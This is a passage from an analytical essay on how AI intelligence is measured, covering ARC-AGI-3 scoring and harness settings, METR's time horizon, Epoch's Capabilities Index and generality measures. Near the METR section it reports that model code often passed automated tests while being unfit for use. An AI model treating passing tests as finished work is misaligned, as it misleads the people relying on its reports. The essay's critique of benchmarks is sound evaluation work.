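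The scoring is a bigger weakness. A failed attempt at a formula scores lower than a copy of the sequence, so GPT-5.2's zero doesn't show that it is worse at abstraction than GPT-4o mini. For a sequence with no pattern, copying is also the best possible answer. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use the perfect score of 1 as the standard for superintelligence, but that score goes "by design" to the same method that measures the complexity of the answers. Resampling the 100 sequences shows only that the scores are stable. The test also can't rank many of the recent language models, since 15 of the 28 in the main table score 0.000.

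C-test ONE offers some evidence on whether memorised knowledge makes a test too easy. Success correlated at −0.16 with the number of facts an item was meant to require, and at −0.60 with the number of transformations. The models did especially badly on items with many transformations and few facts. This fits SuperARC's claim that models are worse at working out unfamiliar rules than at recalling familiar ones, but C-test ONE could detect the difference without removing cultural knowledge.

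## Scores that are defined by a test

C-test ONE grades its items by a quantity that comes from theory. For most tests of AI systems, the designers first choose some tasks and a scoring rule, and people then argue about what the score measures.

### The evidence a score needs

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that a test is supposed to measure but no single procedure defines. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relationships with other attributes and with observable events. A theory of anxiety might predict that patients score higher just before surgery than a month later, and that their scores agree with nurses' ratings. If the predictions come true, we have some reason to think the test measures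 anxiety. If one fails, either the test or the theory could be wrong. Daniell's objection to Wedgwood's temperature scale relied on a failed prediction of this kind.

AI benchmarks often come with much less evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 35% compared the benchmark with others of the same kind, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These judgements are uncertain, since two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

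A test score can mislead even when every answer is graded accurately. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on it and still fail on larger numbers, so the score would overstate its mathematical ability.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, an AI researcher, wanted a test with a theory behind it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills:

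intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *G* / (*P* + *E*) ].

Here θ is the level of skill the system has to reach on a task, and ω is how much the task counts. The sum runs over the possible courses of training *C*, each with probability *p*(*C*), that get the system to that level. The other three quantities are shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task:

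- *G*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing from the shortest program that fits the training data.
- *P* is the share the system already had before training.
- *E* is the share it gained from experience.

Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long and the training data leave 40 of them undetermined, so *G* is 0.4. A system that starts with 30 bits of the solution and takes in 50 bits from experience scores 0.4/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.5 on the task. A system that starts with the same 30 bits but takes in only 10 from experience scores 1.0.

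All three shares depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. As with Kosoy's formula, upper bounds on the complexities don't give a bound on the result.

Hernández-Orallo observes that the ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of this paper, don't use the formula, since people design most of the tasks by hand and calibrate their difficulty on other people. But the tests keep the idea behind it. In the first two versions, the test-taker has to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from only a few examples, which limits experience. The tasks require only "core knowledge", such as the notion of an object or basic geometry, which is meant to put all test-takers on an equal footing.

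The designers still use a little of the mathematics to check that the games in the latest version are new. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on that version, two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each with a series of levels that get harder. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then complete the levels.

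The foundation measures efficiency by counting actions. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for the level is

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the person therefore gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. An agent's score for a game can't exceed the total weight of the levels it finished, however fast it was.

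| Result in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes all five levels with as many actions as the human baseline | 100% |
| Finishes the first three at the baseline, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Finishes all five with twice as many actions | 25% |
| Finishes only the first, at the baseline | 6.7% |

An agent that solves the whole game slowly therefore ranks below one that never gets past the third level. Someone who thinks reaching the goal matters more than speed could reasonably reverse that order.

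*ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about the formula. Its printed equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the version above. Because the score is defined by a procedure, small details of the program, such as when the cap is applied, are part of the definition.

Ten members of the public try each game, and the human baseline *h* is the number of actions taken by the upper-median performer among those who finished the level, such as the third best of five. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten finished each one, not that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs of play that the average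 tester scored 48%.

Most of Chollet's formula has no counterpart in this score. Actions are a rough stand-in for experience. Thinking doesn't lower the score, so a run that costs tens of thousands of dollars can get full marks. The score also leaves out *P*, what the system knew beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving a task from an earlier version of the test, used that version's numbering of colours although the prompt didn't mention it, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data. For a given performance, such knowledge would lower the system's intelligence under the formula, but it can only help on the test.

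### From 0.5% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the four frontier models on the official leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The foundation gave them the same short prompt and no tools. It would not use a specially built *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and sends back its moves, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the harness's builders.

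In July, OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old history. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

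Chollet's response, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, was to allow general settings that any customer can use and to keep forbidding anything made for the benchmark. He accepted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. (The headline's comparison is doubtful. OpenAI's 38.3% is for the public games, whereas the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 seems to be an official score on the hidden games, which are harder.)

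The foundation now publishes results for two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the "provider adapter", keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for a model released in September, and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) includes ARC Prize's figures for that model's successor.

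| Model | Standard or official setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Bridgman would have said that the two columns measure different quantities. If we want a single quantity, we need some idea of what the test is for, because both columns follow the scoring rule. The foundation compares its official test with a person walking into a testing centre for the first time. That person remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, which is a reason to prefer the adapter. But the standard setup treats every model alike, and it also requires the model to decide which discoveries are worth writing down, which could be of interest in its own right.

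The setup also changes how much reasoning effort affects the score. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's result rose from 38.6% to 62.7% as its reasoning effort went from medium to maximum. With the adapter, it got at least 98% at both levels. A researcher using only the standard setup might have concluded that the games need a lot of reasoning, when much of the effort may have gone into recovering lost reasoning.

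The format in which a model receives the game may matter as much. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of one game with different views of the same board. Given the grid as 4,096 numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write programs, it needed 6. The human baseline is about 10, so these results range from zero to the maximum score for the level. This single trial on one level shows that the format can matter, but not how much it matters across the test.

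*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the format is not what holds models back. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1% with a handcrafted harness, using the same interface both times. But a good harness might help interpret the grid, so this example doesn't settle whether the format is a limitation. In another game, the score stayed at zero with the same harness, which is a good reason not to judge a model by its best result with outside help.

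Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate competition for systems that run offline with a score of 72.56%. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but competitors may build their systems for these games. Under Chollet's definition, knowledge that designers put in beforehand counts against a system, so two systems with similar scores could differ greatly in intelligence.

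### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, scores models by their *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from a few seconds to many hours. They gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

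P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. The curve gives it a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour one. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 12 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of up to 18 seconds. For someone who needs reliable work, the one-hour horizon therefore greatly overstates what the model can do. The 18-second estimate also depends heavily on the curve having the right shape.

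The 2025 paper put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The ends of that interval are four doublings apart, or more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. METR said the estimate was extremely noisy because the model had nearly exhausted METR's set of tasks. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, we can tell that its horizon is long but can't estimate it precisely. Much stronger models have come out since, and measuring them this way would take many more tasks that last days or weeks.

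The time a person needs for a task also depends on who the person is. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its software as the people who maintained it, so a horizon of five hours measured with contractors could be less than one hour measured with maintainers. This affects the trend in horizons less than their absolute length, because using one kind of worker throughout multiplies every horizon by about the same amount.

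Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of claims about AI progress, objected in 2025 that the time people need for a task is too arbitrary a measure of how hard it is for a machine. METR's own comparison across fields gives them some support. METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming. A model's horizon therefore varies with the kind of task, and a figure means little unless that kind is stated.

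Automatic marking is another weakness. In a small METR study of real programming tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that the researchers examined was ready to use. It lacked documentation, for example, or broke the project's conventions. A time horizon based on passing tests therefore overstates the length of the tasks a model can be given without anyone checking its work.

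### Epoch's Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can follow AI progress for long, because early models score near zero on a hard one and later models score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, joins many benchmarks together in its Capabilities Index. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have taken different exams. It assumes that

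score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = 1 / (1 + exp(−α*_b* (*C_m* − *D_b*))),

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty and α*_b* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared if other models link their tests.

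The benchmark results don't fix the scale. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving each α. Epoch therefore set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Zero has no special meaning, so a score of 150 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 75, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

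The fit also breaks down for a benchmark on which every model scores zero. Suppose the best model has a capability of 160 and α is 0.2. Its predicted score is 1.8% at a difficulty of 180 and 0.03% at a difficulty of 200. Since its actual score is zero, a higher difficulty always fits a little better, and the best value is infinite. A penalty for extreme values would give a finite answer, but the penalty would mostly determine it. The index therefore can't rank two unsolved benchmarks. Failure rates have the same weakness, which C-test ONE avoids.

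Models with the same score can also differ greatly. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable on Epoch's index. Yet on the alignment part of another benchmark, Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%, mostly because Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz also found that most users' feedback on Astra was negative, and describes the model as highly intelligent but bad at working out what the user wants. If few of the benchmarks in the index test for that, the index can summarise them accurately without measuring what users complain about.

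### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose giving up on measuring intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests: generality (systems should do well on many tasks), stability (some fixed set of tasks captures what matters), and realism (a real property called intelligence explains success). They would keep only generality.

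Part of their case is that models rank differently on the ARC tests than on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on practical tasks such as answering questions. This is a fair criticism of anyone who picks a model for office work by its ARC score, but it is weaker evidence against intelligence itself, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout.

They also argue that intelligence doesn't explain performance. Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, but this could be because the tasks have overlapping demands. Epoch's formula has the form of their realism assumption, with one hidden number that accounts for a model's results on all tasks. A good fit would show that one number summarises the results well, but not that the number stands for a single ability inside the model.

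Dhar and colleagues define generality as average performance over tasks drawn from a distribution *Q*:

generality of *M* = average of *f_M*(*t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*,

where *f_M*(*t*) is the model's performance on task *t*, from 0 to 1. Apart from the weights, this is much the same as universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter set the weights by simplicity, while Dhar and colleagues leave *Q* open and ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks. But a sample can represent only some larger set, and someone has to say which. A hospital and a software company would choose different sets and could rank the same two models in opposite orders. For either of them that is no problem. It becomes one if generality is supposed to be a property of the model.

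Later in the paper they argue that an average is not enough, because one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They then define generality as 1/*S*, where *S* measures how widely a model's successes spread over levels of difficulty:

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*.

Here ψ(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the model's successes. Used alone, the formula can give a weaker model a higher score. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of 3.5, while a model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a generality of only 0.11, even though it solves everything the first does and much more. Generality therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of ability. It also requires a scale of difficulty, so we must again choose between human time, a fitted population of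 models and the complexity of the solution.

They also claim that testing on *n* tasks with *m* examples each reduces the error in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). This is true of the random error within the chosen tasks but not of the error from the choice of tasks. Suppose a model's performance varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. Ten tasks then give a standard error of about 9.5 points, even with a thousand questions in each, whereas the formula gives about half a point. Their derivation includes a term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, but the final formula leaves it out. An evaluation of generality therefore needs many different tasks far more than many questions per task.

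Doing without a theoretical definition is still attractive in practice, because people can judge a score by what it predicts. They could check whether GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% or its 70.3% better predicts its success in new games, or in an office job where it has to learn unfamiliar software. They would have to agree on which successes to predict, but not on what intelligence is. The 100% could predict better when an employer keeps the model's reasoning between steps, and the 70.3% when the employer doesn't.
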